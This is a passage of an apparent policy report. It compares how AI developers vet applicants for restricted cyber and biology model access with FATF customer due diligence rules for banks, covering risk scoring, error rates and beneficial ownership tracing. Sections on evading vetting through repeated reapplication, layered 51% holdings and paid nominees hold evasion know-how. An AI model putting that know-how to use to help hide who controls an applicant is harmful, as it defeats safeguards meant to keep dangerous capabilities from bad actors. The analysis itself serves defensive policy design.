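Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth together with the US government. The work in this tier includes attacks on flight operating systems, power grids and the systems that move money between banks. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic directs most infrastructure operators to Defense Access. Applicants have to explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. FATF sets no such test of need for banks, and a customer who asks for an ordinary account does not have to explain why a more limited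 one would not be enough.

An applicant who qualifies for a lower tier gets it while Anthropic considers the higher one. This is more cautious than letting a bank open a limited account before it has verified the customer, because Anthropic's applicant has already met the conditions for the lower tier. Approval covers only cybersecurity, so a tester with Red Team Access who asks about dangerous biological viruses meets the same blocks as before.

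### Google, and access for biologists

Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September 2026. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) lists the three groups that the program admits first: governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and the technology platforms on which much other software depends. These groups get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and repairing flaws. Flynn reports more than 650 partners.

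Google's cloud customers apply to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* through their existing sales account team. As of 28 November 2026, Google promised background checks on each applicant's security history and its "record of ethical operations". This is the clearest mention of past conduct in any of the three developers' cybersecurity programs. Only a partner's internal security teams may use the model, and the partner must track which employees use it. Google describes no tiers within the program, but other cloud customers can use the same repair tool with publicly available models, so there are in effect two levels of access, and Google chooses who gets the higher one.

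Biology poses the same problem as cybersecurity, because a vaccine maker and someone planning an attack may both ask how a virus enters a cell. OpenAI has several access arrangements for biology. As of July 2026, its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offered less restricted services to select institutions with a service agreement, after a review of their governance, biosafety and security. OpenAI has also built a separate model for life scientists, GPT-Rosalind. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that it was released in April to select enterprise customers. According to OpenAI's *Request access* (27 July version), an institution that wanted the model had to show legitimate research with clear public benefit, controls against misuse by its own staff, and one named person accountable for safety. Finally, it had to complete a government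 identity check and provide basic business information.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out another route for biologists who need only the ordinary models. Under its terms as of 1 September 2026, applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and their research must be consistent with their institution's mission. Banks similarly check whether payments fit a customer's business. A veterinary institute that wants to study bird flu would easily meet this condition, but an advertising agency with the same request would not. The institution must also tell OpenAI about any material change to the information in its application and report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

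These programs are for institutions. OpenAI asks biologists for an institution that will take responsibility for them, whereas independent security researchers can get the lower tier of Daybreak or of Anthropic's program on their own.

Anthropic was still setting up its program for biology in August 2026. Its *Expanding support for scientists* explains that the Fable models blocked professional questions about biology and drug development, so scientists had to use the less capable Opus models. The company was working with the US government on access to Mythos for life scientists and had enrolled the first participants. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reports that when a customer asks Fable 5 about virology, toxicology or the design of molecules, a weaker model, Opus 5, answers instead. An unverified scientist therefore gets a less capable assistant rather than a refusal, which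 is similar to a bank's capped account.

### The programs beside FATF's rules

The table compares what FATF requires of banks with what OpenAI and Anthropic have published.

| Element | FATF's rule for banks | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Identify and verify the customer and the person acting for it | Business records, identity document, or both | Name, address and registration number; representative's identity document |
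| Ownership | Find the beneficial owner and take reasonable measures to verify him | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Purpose | Understand what the account is for | Intended use; biology research must fit the institution's mission | Description of the security work; work for clients needs its own approval |
| Product risk | Treat some products as higher risk | Stronger models need a higher approval | More dangerous techniques need a higher tier |
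| Enhanced evidence | Ask more, for example about the source of the money | Security skills and defensive plans; verified security setup for GPT-6 Cyber | Certificates, accreditations, test reports, client references |
| Senior approval | The bank's senior management accepts higher-risk customers | Not mentioned; the customer's administrator must submit the application | US government takes part in Specialized reviews; no internal approver mentioned |
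| Refusal | Open no account, or end the relationship, and consider a report | Applicant keeps existing access | Applicant keeps the general models and any lower tier; may reapply after seven days |
| Review | Monitor the customer and keep information up to date | Biology customers must report changes; OpenAI may ask for more documents | Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time |

The two developers' access checks most closely match customer due diligence in how they treat purpose, product risk and enhanced evidence. Both developers ask customers to state what they will do, and Anthropic in particular asks for more as the capability increases. The Red Team application resembles the checks a bank makes on wealthy foreign clients.

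Beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the customer, are the largest omission. Anthropic asks for a company's name, address and registration number, and OpenAI asks for much the same, but neither lists beneficial owners among the information an applicant must supply. Egan and Heim had wanted cloud providers to collect this information. If an unknown investor bought 60% of an accredited, reputable testing firm through a holding company, the firm's name, registration number, certificates and administrator would all stay the same, so it could fill in the application just as it would have before the sale.

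The developers may still check ownership. OpenAI's "compliance or risk screening" could well include it, and a company may keep some checks secret so that applicants cannot prepare for them. A developer that bars customers with certain owners, as some do, must have some way of finding out who the owners are, even if it only asks. For banks, though, the law requires a search for the owner and a supervisor can examine whether the bank does it, so an outsider does not have to guess from the application form.

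Developers also differ from banks in what they grade. A bank rates the customer, so two people who ask for the same account can face different questions. Under Anthropic's published terms, the level of checks depends mainly on the tier the applicant requests and, for Red Team Access, on the type of organization. Two testing firms of the same type face the same checks, whatever their countries, owners or history. OpenAI includes "risk considerations" among its factors but does not say what they are. The public part of these programs therefore covers FATF's product factors well but its customer factors only thinly.

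FATF wants a senior manager at the bank to accept a risky customer, whereas the AI developers' published terms ask for sign-off from the customer. OpenAI requires an administrator to submit the application, and Anthropic requires a company officer to sign off before a firm uses its access for clients. These signatures help assign blame afterwards. FATF's rule is meant to ensure that someone inside the bank who can refuse profitable business reviews the case before the account opens. OpenAI and Anthropic may well have such a person, but they do not mention one.

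Refusal is much milder in AI than in banking. A bank must turn away a customer it cannot check, while an applicant refused by OpenAI or Anthropic can still use the ordinary model. This is kinder to honest people with poor paperwork, and it does the developer little harm as long as the standard safeguards hold. It also gives a dishonest applicant more chances. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts a fraudulent Red Team application 5% of the time. With a two-week review and a seven-day wait before reapplying, a fraudster could try about 17 times in a year and would have a 58% chance of getting through at least once if the attempts were independent. They would not really be independent, because Anthropic can compare a new application with the last one, but only if it recognizes the applicant. A fraudster who returns under a new company name tests both the identity check and the review of evidence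 again.

### Two published designs

Differential access, a strategy that appeared in 2025, is the published design most similar to the cybersecurity programs. It aims to give defenders better AI than attackers can get. The developer measures how capable a model is at hacking, then judges how securely each defender could handle the model and how much the rest of society depends on that defender. The developer promotes the widest possible access to weak models, manages access to stronger ones through tiers, and refuses the most dangerous ones to everyone except a chosen few. Under the tiers, a maker of operating systems might get nearly unrestricted use, a small security firm might get a version with partly relaxed safeguards, and everyone else might get the standard version.

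Google's order of admission, with governments and critical infrastructure first, also reflects the benefit of granting access, as does OpenAI's interest in whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity as a whole. FATF standards have no counterpart to this. A bank asks only whether a customer might abuse an account, not whether society would gain from it. A developer that also counts the benefit can justify a risk that a bank would have to avoid, for example by admitting an operating-system maker that may repair flaws for a billion people. It can also leave out applicants who pose no danger. A rural water utility may be honest and badly exposed to attack, yet rank low because it could not keep the access secure. The design is meant to reach such places through firms that provide security to many customers.

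Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, start from the AI system. They propose three tiers. Systems for learning would be open to anyone, even anonymously, systems for exploration would go to registered and identified users, and frontier systems only to vetted organizations. A regulator scores each system from 1 to 3 on capability $C$, autonomy $A$, the consequences of failure in its field $D$, and its declared use and demonstrated safety $S$. The highest score decides the tier:

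$$T = \max\{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S\}$$

A school mathematics tutor that runs on a frontier model might score 1 for use, autonomy and field but 3 for capability, which would put it in tier 3. Toh and Jain state that a harmless purpose cannot lower the tier set by capability. FATF is more lenient because it allows a reassuring factor to offset a worrying one. The stricter rule is harder to game, since a developer cannot lower its product's tier by calling it educational.

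They also define the breadth of access $X$, which runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download the model anonymously), and require that

$$X \leq B(C, A, D, S)$$

The limit $B$ must not rise as capability, autonomy or consequence rises, and must not fall as demonstrated safety improves. Toh and Jain give no values for $B$ and label their illustrative curves as not measured. The formula therefore shows which way access should change but not by how much, so a developer could not use it to choose between 25 users and 75.

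Their rule would also be hard to apply to Fable and Mythos, because Toh and Jain do not say whether a regulator should score the underlying model alone or together with its safeguards. If the regulator scored the model alone, both versions would fall in tier 3, since good safeguards widen access only within a tier, and Anthropic could not sell either one to the general public. It could do so only if the regulator scored the model and its safeguards as one system.

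Toh and Jain want national AI safety institutes and an international standards body to define the tiers and administer access. Their proposal is closer to FATF's arrangement than any program now operating. Each developer currently sets its own conditions, and Anthropic's approval of one account does not extend to the same customer's other accounts. The US government takes part in only two of the programs above, both Anthropic's. Toh and Jain concede that their scheme needs institutions to run it and relies on a young science of evaluation. They also concede that it concentrates capability in fewer hands and that some developers will publish their models regardless.

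All four scores in Toh and Jain's model describe the AI rather than the person who wants to use it. Tier 3 is for "vetted organizations", but Toh and Jain do not say what the vetting should consist of or how a regulator would tell a good applicant from a bad one. A regulator that adopted their tiers would still need rules like those in FATF's Recommendation 10 to decide who qualifies for each tier.

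## How are customers and products scored, and how often are the scores right?

FATF does not assign weights to its risk factors, so each bank has to decide how to combine them. Many banks score each factor and add up the weighted scores to get a customer risk score, which determines the level of checks. An AI developer could score its applicants the same way. The calculation is simple, but it can give a moderate score to a customer with one extreme risk and several mild ones. Banks also seldom find out how often their scores are right.

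### How a bank builds a score

A bank first assesses how criminals could exploit its products, customers, countries and sales channels. This business-wide risk assessment helps it choose what to ask about each customer. The European Supervisory Authorities, three EU agencies for banking, insurance and securities, suggested questions in *The Risk Factors Guidelines* (2018), which they have since revised. Many overlap with FATF's examples, but some are more specific. Does the customer work in a trade prone to corruption, such as arms or public procurement? Do credible reports link him to crime? Does he want more secrecy than seems reasonable, or have personal ties to a risky country? How complex is the product? If someone else introduced the customer, does a regulator supervise that person?

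The bank then decides how much each answer should count. For example, a man with relatives in a country where terrorists operate might score high for country risk, but the bank may give those family ties little weight if he only wants a pension that he cannot cash in early.

The agencies limit this freedom. No single factor should unduly influence the weighting, and a customer's profitability must not affect the rating. It must be possible for a customer to be rated high-risk, so a bank cannot set the top cut-off too high for any customer to reach. Where the law always treats a case as high-risk, the bank's weights cannot lower the rating. Staff must be able to override an automatic score, and should record their reasons. A bank that buys its scoring software must still understand how the software combines the factors.

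Setting the cut-offs between low, medium and high risk is partly a staffing decision. If a bank lowers the cut-off for high risk, its staff have to carry out enhanced checks on more customers.

Scores also go out of date. A customer's business may change, so the bank rescores him at intervals or after an unusual event. Crime changes too, so the bank recalibrates the scoring by comparing old scores with what happened later and adjusting the weights and cut-offs. If customers rated high cause trouble no more often than customers rated medium, the factors that separate the two groups are not predicting risk. Many banks have neglected even the rescoring. Nie, Liu and Wang (2025), in *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems*, describe traditional systems in which a rating could stay the same for years unless an employee changed it by hand.

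### A small security firm applies

Suppose a small security firm applies to buy access to a model that can write working exploits. The model's developer scores each factor from 1 (lowest risk) to 5 (highest). The numbers in this example are invented.

| Factor | What the developer finds | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Three years old, known owners, a few client references | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
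| Product | A model that writes working exploits | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Country | Little crime and effective controls | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Channel | Remote application with a checked identity document | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The total is the weighted sum of the scores:

$$R = \sum_i w_i s_i = 0.6 + 1.5 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 2.9$$

If the developer treats totals below 2 as low and totals of 3.5 or more as high, the firm is rated medium and gets standard checks, even though it has asked for the most dangerous product the developer sells.

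This happens because adding the scores lets a good score on one factor offset a bad score on another. The firm's safe home country lowers the total, even though it has no bearing on what an exploit can do to a hospital. And because customer and product have equal weights, an applicant scored 5 for customer and 2 for product would also total 2.9. The developer would therefore treat a suspicious firm asking for a mild tool the same as a decent firm asking for a dangerous one.

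Raising the weight of the product is a poor remedy, because it corrects this firm's rating but makes other ratings wrong. The firm's other three factors average 2, so the product would need half the total weight to bring the firm up to 3.5. Another applicant might have the worst possible scores for customer, country and channel but want a harmless product scored 1. He totals 3.8 under the original weights and is rated high. Under the new weights he totals 3.0 and drops to medium.

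An override works better. Under this rule, anyone who applies for a product scored 5 gets enhanced checks, whatever their total score. The security firm moves up to high risk, so the developer verifies who owns it, calls one of its clients, examines how it would protect the access, and has a senior manager approve the application. An honest firm can pass these checks, so the override doesn't amount to a refusal. FATF likewise makes enhanced checks compulsory in some cases. For example, a bank may not let the low crime rate in a foreign minister's country offset the risk of her position.

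Staff can also override individual scores. An analyst might raise the security firm's score after noticing that it shares an address with an applicant the developer rejected last month, which no factor in the table covers. Downward overrides are more dangerous, because a salesman pursuing a large contract will look for reasons to call his client safe. If staff record their reasons for each override, an auditor can at least look for a pattern.

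### Capability thresholds as product scores

Developers already score their products for dangerous abilities. Before releasing a model, a developer may test it for abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended network unaided, and compare the results with predefined levels called capability thresholds. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards, narrower access or both. The developer decides this before assessing any customers, much as a bank classes private banking as riskier than a pension before anyone opens an account.

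A threshold measures how much damage a bad user could do, but it doesn't help identify bad users. In the example above, the product adds 1.5 to the total of every applicant for the exploit-writing model, so it cannot rank them. It makes more sense to use the threshold to set the minimum level of checks, and the other three factors to rank the applicants for that model. Anthropic's published tiers already use thresholds to set minimum checks.

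A bank also has to infer how risky a product is from past cases and the product's features. A developer can run the same test on a model a thousand times without waiting for a crime. But if the tests miss a dangerous ability, every customer gets the model on terms that are too loose, whereas a bank that misjudges one launderer lets in only that launderer. The model's score can also go out of date if users later find better ways to draw the ability out.

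Toh and Jain leave open whether to score a model alone or together with its safeguards, and the European guidelines could support either choice. The guidelines define risk as inherent risk, meaning the level before a firm acts to reduce it. By that definition, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos would get the same score, since they differ only in their safeguards. But the guidelines also treat caps on transactions as a feature of the product, so a bank can score a capped account lower than an uncapped one on the same payment system. If a developer likewise treats safeguards as part of the product, Fable and Mythos are two products, and Fable scores lower for as long as its safeguards hold.

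### What a good score finds

To see how often a score could be right, suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, 100 of whom launder money. Its score flags 80% of the launderers and 5% of the honest customers as high-risk. Everyone else stays in the low-risk tier.

| | Launderers | Honest customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 49,995 | 50,075 |
| Low tier | 20 | 949,905 | 949,925 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

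Only 80 of the 50,075 flagged customers are launderers, or 0.16%. The general formula, where $\pi$ is the proportion of launderers among all customers, $t$ the proportion of launderers the score flags and $f$ the proportion of honest customers it flags, is

$$P(\text{launderer} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

The result is low because $\pi$ is tiny. Honest customers outnumber launderers by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than true ones. For half of the flagged customers to be launderers, the bank would have to wrongly flag only about one in 12,500 honest customers instead of one in 20.

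How useful the score is depends on what the bank does with the flag. Closing every flagged account would be terrible, because the bank would throw out 625 honest customers for each launderer. But the score is quite good for choosing whom to check more closely. If the bank picked 50,075 customers at random, it would expect to find five launderers among them, so the score does 16 times better than chance. The checks would still take an enormous amount of work. At the seven hours per risky customer assumed in the earlier example of a bank's staff hours, the bank would spend about 350,000 hours on enhanced checks, or roughly 4,400 for each launderer found, even if the checks never missed one.

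The 20 launderers in the low tier are harder to catch because they get the bank's lightest checks and their low rating gives staff a reason not to look again.

Overall accuracy is almost useless for judging the score. The score puts 95% of customers in the right group, but a bank that flagged nobody would get 99.99% right and miss every customer it should have flagged.

Scoring might work better for a restricted AI program than for a bank. The program has far fewer applicants than a bank has customers, and attackers may well make up a larger share of them, because the tool is useful for attacks. Suppose that ten of 1,000 applicants are bad and the score is as accurate as before. It would flag eight of the ten and about 50 honest applicants, so roughly one flagged applicant in seven would be bad. A developer could examine all 58 in depth. But nobody has published the real proportion of bad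 applicants, and if it were one in 10,000, the developer would have the same problem as the bank.

### Why banks do not know their error rates

The example assumes that somebody knows who the 100 launderers are, but in practice the bank knows only the ones it has caught. Laundering has no direct victim to complain, as Jensen and Iosifidis (2023) point out in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*, so it can go undetected for longer than a crime like credit card fraud. Banks also hear little about what happened to the customers they reported. A bank may therefore have to rely on its own staff's judgment when it labels a customer as bad.

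Those labels make the score look more accurate than it is. Suppose the bank investigates all its flagged customers and exposes 40 of the 80 launderers among them. It barely looks at the low tier and exposes one of the 20 there by luck. The score had flagged 40 of the 41 known launderers, so the bank concludes that it catches 98% of launderers, when it actually catches 80%. If the bank recalibrates on these cases, it will focus even more on the kinds of customers it was already investigating.

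A bank could estimate how many launderers are in its low tier by picking low-tier customers at random and checking them thoroughly. With 20 launderers among 949,925 customers, it would need about 47,500 full checks on average to find one, and several times as many for a usable estimate. A small AI program could carry out this kind of audit much more easily.

### Rules against machine learning

Most scores like the one above depend on experts' judgement about which factors to include and how to weight them. A machine-learning system could instead learn from past customers which combinations of features were associated with crime, but it is not yet known whether it would rate customers better than experts do. Jensen and Iosifidis describe eight studies of customer or company ratings, and nearly all of them show how hard it is to get labels.

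| Who the researchers rated | Size of the data | How they knew who was risky |
|---|---|---|
| Clients of an unnamed financial institution | About 2.4 million clients | They did not: a program sorted clients into seven groups, and the researchers called two of them risky |
| Brazilian exporters | 819,990 firms | They did not: a program picked out 20 firms with unusual records |
| Clients of a Vietnamese bank | 8,020 transactions | They added 25 simulated launderers |
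| Clients of an Italian factoring firm, which buys unpaid invoices | 288 labelled clients, 33,670 transactions | A link to a money laundering trial |
| Clients of a US financial institution | 494 clients over 13 periods | Risk ratings the clients already had |
| Clients of a Mexican financial institution | 181 clients | An existing label of high or low risk |
| Suppliers to a company on trial for laundering | 335 suppliers | An investigation had found 23 colluders; the researchers treated the rest as honest |
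| Chilean firms, for false invoices | 582,161 firms, 1,692 of them labelled | A label of fraudulent or not |

As Jensen and Iosifidis describe them, none of the eight studies compares a bank's rule-based ratings with a machine-learning model's ratings of the same customers and checks both against what those customers actually did. A bank would need that comparison before replacing one method with the other.

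The Italian study comes closest to testing accuracy, because its labels came from court cases rather than the firm's own suspicions. Jensen and Iosifidis call its performance impressive. Its best predictors described whom a client dealt with, such as how many others paid him and from where, and this information would not appear on a form filled in at account opening. But the sample was small, at 288 clients, and court cases only include launderers who were caught.

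A model trained on existing ratings, as in the American study, learns to imitate the people who gave them, including their mistakes. In the Mexican study, the researchers also tested their model on the same 181 clients it had learned from, so its fit is little evidence of how well it would rate new clients. They found that clients with more seniority were riskier. If seniority means time with the institution, this goes against the common assumption that a long relationship is reassuring, but the institution had also had more time to become suspicious of those clients.

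Nie and colleagues are more hopeful about machine learning and report high accuracy, but their figures are for transaction alerts, not customer ratings. El Harras and Salahddine (2025) write in *Tracking financial crime through code and law* that even for alerts, replacing rules with machine learning remains more an aspiration than a reality. Nie and colleagues also warn that learned profiles can repeat the biases in old data, for example by penalizing customers from certain places or occupations too heavily. Weights set by an expert can do this too, but anyone can read them in a table like the one for the security firm.

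### What supervisors find

Supervisors have looked at how firms rate customers, but not at whether the ratings are correct. In 2025, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed building societies, electronic-money firms, wealth managers and others. *Risk assessment processes and controls in firms* reports that most had a business-wide risk assessment, but few had tailored it to their own business. Some used sub-factors and weights to rate customers. Very few had documented any action resulting from their risk assessment, and only a few had considered how to keep testing and refreshing their models. The FCA used a questionnaire, written policies and interviews, which can show that a firm lacks a proper method but not how often a proper method gives the wrong answer.

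In a later review of asset managers and similar firms, just over a fifth had no business-wide risk assessment or an incomplete one, and some had no formal customer risk assessment, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Asset management and alternative firms' financial crime controls* (2026). In mid-2026, the EU's anti-money laundering authority was consulting on common guidelines for business-wide assessments. EMA (2026), a trade body for electronic-money firms, broadly supported the idea.

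A correct rating is also useless if the firm doesn't act on it. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes findings in relation to firms' customer due diligence processes* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the FCA criticized policies that did not explain what extra measures enhanced checks involve. Under such a policy, staff could correctly rate a customer as high-risk and then check him like everyone else. A 2011 review by the British regulator at the time had already found that more than half the banks it surveyed had failed to carry out the required extra checks on high-risk customers, with some explaining that the customers were "very nice".

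### Do banks respond to risk at all?

Three political scientists, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, tested this directly by setting up a dozen companies around the world and emailing some 5,000 banks to ask for a corporate account. *Banking bad?* (2024) summarizes the experiment, and an earlier conference draft, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), gives the design. Each bank got three emails, at least three months apart, from companies the researchers assigned at random. Every email described a consultancy, stated its revenue and asked which documents the bank would need.

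The companies in the emails differed in risk. Those from Australia and New Zealand served as the harmless baseline. Others came from the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles (tax havens), from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh (corruption), or from Pakistan (terrorist financing). Some emails added a sentence, for instance that the owner insisted on keeping his identity secret. The stated revenue was more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

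The researchers sorted the outcomes into four groups: no reply, a refusal, an offer that required proof of the owner's identity, and an offer that did not. Before publishing results, they described the experiment to 116 scholars of international political economy, who predicted that banks would react strongly to risk.

The banks reacted only weakly to risk. In the draft's results, the Pakistani companies and the demand for secrecy drew more refusals, and fewer offers both with and without an identity check. The banks turned some risky customers away, but Findley and colleagues found no sign that they checked the rest more closely. Companies from corrupt countries got fewer replies than the baseline but otherwise much the same treatment. Tax-haven companies that received an answer met fewer identity checks, the opposite of what FATF intends. A company with $30 million in revenue fared no better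 than one with $500,000, so greed does not explain the pattern. About 7,000 firms that set up companies and arrange accounts for clients seemed even less sensitive to risk than the banks.

The researchers' explanation is that banks work from scripts. Like other large organizations, they train staff to answer every request of a given type in the same way, but the risk-based approach requires staff to treat each request differently.

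Findley and colleagues describe the strength of their finding differently in different places. In the draft, they call banks "remarkably insensitive" to risk, and in their 2024 summary they say that the rules don't work. In the abstract filed with the replication data, they more mildly call banks "moderately responsive to risk" and report small effects. All three descriptions are compatible with a real but weak response to risk, and the mildest seems the safest.

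The experiment is also limited by its low response rate. Banks answered only 3,532 of 15,563 emails (22.7%). Some may have ignored emails to reject risky customers, but about 75% of the banks had also ignored an innocuous test email, so most of the silence probably had nothing to do with risk. The experiment also covers only the first exchange of emails, and a bank that replied with a standard list of documents might have examined the customer much more closely after receiving them.

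The experiment is better evidence that some banks skip a basic duty than that they fail to apply enhanced checks to risky customers. FATF requires a bank to identify the owner of every company, risky or not, so a perfect bank would ask all twelve companies for proof, and its coded results would show no difference between them. The four outcomes used in the coding do not cover enhanced checks, such as asking where the money came from.

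The study also did not measure how well banks catch criminals. The researchers told the banks the truth about their companies, partly because lying to a bank can be a crime. The companies were harmless, so a bank that accepted one ignored a warning sign but did not take on a money launderer.

An AI developer can authorize testers to lie to its own program, so it could have them submit 50 fraudulent applications and count how many its reviewers flag. If they flagged 40, the developer could estimate that its score catches about 80% of such applicants, with the true rate probably between 67% and 89%. The developer would know which applications were fraudulent, as banks almost never do, but the estimate would cover only the kinds of fraud its testers had thought of.

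## Can a check on an organization reveal who controls it?

A company can give OpenAI or Anthropic its true name, address and registration number, and have a real employee present a genuine passport, yet still be working for someone neither developer would knowingly serve. To learn who controls the company, a developer would have to trace its owners. Banks have a similar duty under Recommendation 10, which in CFATF's copy of the standards requires them to understand a company's ownership and control structure and be satisfied that they know who the beneficial owner is.

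### FATF's ownership test

Under the interpretive note to Recommendation 10, a bank looks for a company's beneficial owner in three steps. The first is to look for any natural person who ultimately has a controlling ownership interest. What counts as controlling depends on the company's structure, and FATF's usual example of a threshold is 25%, so a company can have several beneficial owners.

If nobody holds such a stake, or if the bank doubts that the people who hold it are in charge, the bank looks for anyone who controls the company by other means. A founder with 5% of the shares may have the right to appoint most of the directors. A lender may be able to take over if the company misses a payment, or a father may tell his daughter how to vote her shares.

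If that search also finds nobody, the bank identifies the senior manager as a last resort. This is usually the chief executive, who may be an employee the real owner can dismiss. The file on a company whose owner has hidden himself well can look the same as the file on a company with a thousand small investors, where naming the manager is the proper result.

### Two majorities in a row

Suppose a security firm applies for a restricted AI model. A holding company in a permitted country owns 51% of the firm, and a parent company in a country that the developer bars owns 51% of the holding company. Unconnected investors own the rest of both. Two common ways to work out the parent's position give very different answers.

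One is to multiply the stakes along the chain:

$$0.51 \times 0.51 = 0.2601$$

The parent has 26% of the applicant, just over FATF's example threshold. This figure measures the parent's share of the profits. If the applicant pays out $1 million, the holding company receives $510,000, and if it passes all of that on, the parent receives $260,100.

The other way is to follow the majorities. The parent outvotes everyone else at the holding company, so it chooses the directors there. Those directors vote the holding company's 51% of the applicant, so they choose the applicant's directors too. The parent therefore controls any decision that a simple majority can settle, even though 74% of the profits go to other people. A developer worried about who will use its model should care more about votes than dividends. The choice of method decides the outcome under any ban that starts at half of the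 shares, as Anthropic's does, because the parent's share of the applicant is only 26% even though it holds a majority at each step.

A bank would not stop its search at the parent, because a beneficial owner has to be a human being. If one man owns 90% of the parent, multiplying the stakes puts his share of the applicant at $0.9 \times 0.2601$, or 23.4%. That is under 25%, although he controls every company in the chain.

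By adding companies to the chain, an owner can also easily evade a test that multiplies stakes. With $n$ layers of 51% ownership, the multiplied stake is $0.51^n$, which is 13% for three layers and 7% for four. Each added company roughly halves the multiplied stake without changing who has control.

Following majorities has a different weakness because it ignores any stake of half or less. Suppose the parent owns 49% of the holding company and thousands of small investors who never vote own the rest. The parent still wins every vote, but it has no majority, and its multiplied stake is 24.99%. Only the second step of FATF's test, control by other means, could reveal its control. The EU's new anti-money laundering regulation, adopted in 2024 and due to apply from July 2027, combines the two methods. It requires multiplying the stakes along each chain and adding the results, and separately checking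 for anyone who controls a company in the chain.

### Splitting the stake among nominees

The parent can defeat both calculations by paying five people to hold 20% of the applicant each. They agree privately to vote as the parent directs and to hand over their dividends. On paper, the applicant has five unrelated shareholders, none with 25% or a majority.

| Arrangement | Parent's multiplied stake | Majority at every step? |
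|---|---|---|
| Parent owns 51% of the holding company, which owns 51% of the applicant | 26% | Yes |
| The same, with a third 51% layer | 13% | Yes |
| Parent owns 49% of the holding company, which owns 51% of the applicant | Just under 25% | No |
| Five nominees hold 20% of the applicant each | None on paper | No |

In the last row, the person who controls the parent is the applicant's beneficial owner under FATF's definition, and an honest applicant would name him. The calculation gives the wrong answer because someone has lied about its inputs.

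A lower threshold makes it harder for a parent to hide its control behind nominees. If the rule covers anyone with at least 25%, the parent needs five nominees, and at 10% it needs eleven. Each must be a real person who will keep quiet and not steal the shares. But a parent with money and patience can find eleven people, and a 10% threshold also makes honest companies report many more small investors.

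Payments are the best way to spot nominees. If five seemingly unrelated shareholders all bought their shares with money from the same account, or all forward their dividends to one address, they are probably connected. A bank that holds the accounts can see this. An AI developer sees only what the customer types and how it pays its bill, so it would have to ask the shareholders where they got the money and find a way to check their answers.

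### What FATF asks of countries

A bank can trace owners more easily if the state has already collected their names. Under Recommendation 24, each country should assess how criminals could misuse its companies and make sure its authorities can quickly get adequate, accurate and up-to-date information about who owns them. Since FATF strengthened the recommendation in March 2022, companies must hold this information themselves, and the country must also keep it in a register or use an equally efficient mechanism. The country must also stop companies from issuing new bearer shares and make nominees disclose that they are nominees.

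Recommendation 25 covers trusts, in which a trustee manages property for the benefit of others. A trust has no shares, so a 25% threshold makes little sense. The trustee must instead keep information on the settlor who provided the property, the trustees, any protector who supervises them, the beneficiaries, and anyone else with effective control. If a trust owns part of an AI applicant, the developer could need all of these names for one shareholder.

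### Shell companies by email

Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested firms that set up companies for customers before running their experiment on banks, which found only a weak response to risk. FATF requires these formation agents, like banks, to identify beneficial owners. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), a preliminary conference paper, reports both rounds of the experiment on formation agents and compares the results with countries' laws.

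The researchers wrote to the agents as fictitious consultants who wanted a company that would limit their liability, reduce their taxes and keep their business confidential. They asked what it would cost and which identity documents the agent needed. In the first round, around 2010 and 2011, they made 7,146 approaches to 3,773 agents. EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* gives slightly different totals of 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 180 countries. In the second round, in 2020 and 2021, the researchers made about 5,400 approaches to a new and larger pool of agents.

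| Outcome | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Agent wanted an authenticated identity document | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Agent wanted an identity document, but not authenticated | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Agent wanted no identity document | 8.7% | 10% |

Of the agents that replied in the first round, 22% were willing to form a company without any identification. Including those that would accept an unauthenticated copy, almost half failed to ask for proper identification, which is the figure reported by Life & Letters (2014), a University of Texas magazine.

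Findley and colleagues also report the average number of agents a customer would have to approach before one offered an untraceable company. In the first round it was about 10 in rich OECD countries, 12 in developing countries and more than 25 in offshore financial centres. Agents in tax havens obeyed the rule best, even though tax havens have the worst reputation. American agents seldom answered, but 274 of the 660 who did required no identification.

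*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (American Journal of Political Science, 2014) reports that agents followed the identification rule less often when the customer offered to pay a premium. When the request hinted at terrorism, fewer agents offered an anonymous company, but fewer also replied in a way that followed the rule.

Compliance had not improved ten years later. In the second round, about a quarter of the replies asked for no identification, and the average number of approaches needed fell from 11 to ten. Findley and colleagues put little weight on these small differences because the pool of agents had changed and the researchers had found the agents through internet searches, not from an official list. An agent that asked for no identification by email might also still have required a passport before filing the papers. The experiment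 is therefore better evidence of how agents answer a stranger's enquiry than of how many untraceable companies they form.

Agents in countries with stricter laws tended to comply better in the first round. Findley and colleagues scored countries' rules on financial secrecy and money laundering, and they call the relationship between score and compliance relatively strong. But the score accounted for only 17% of the variation in how well agents complied, and compliance in the United States was far worse than expected from its laws.

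For an AI developer, this means a certificate of incorporation can be authentic even though nobody checked who was buying the company. Findley and colleagues put the price of a shell company at between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, and the wait at hours or days.

### What the registers contain

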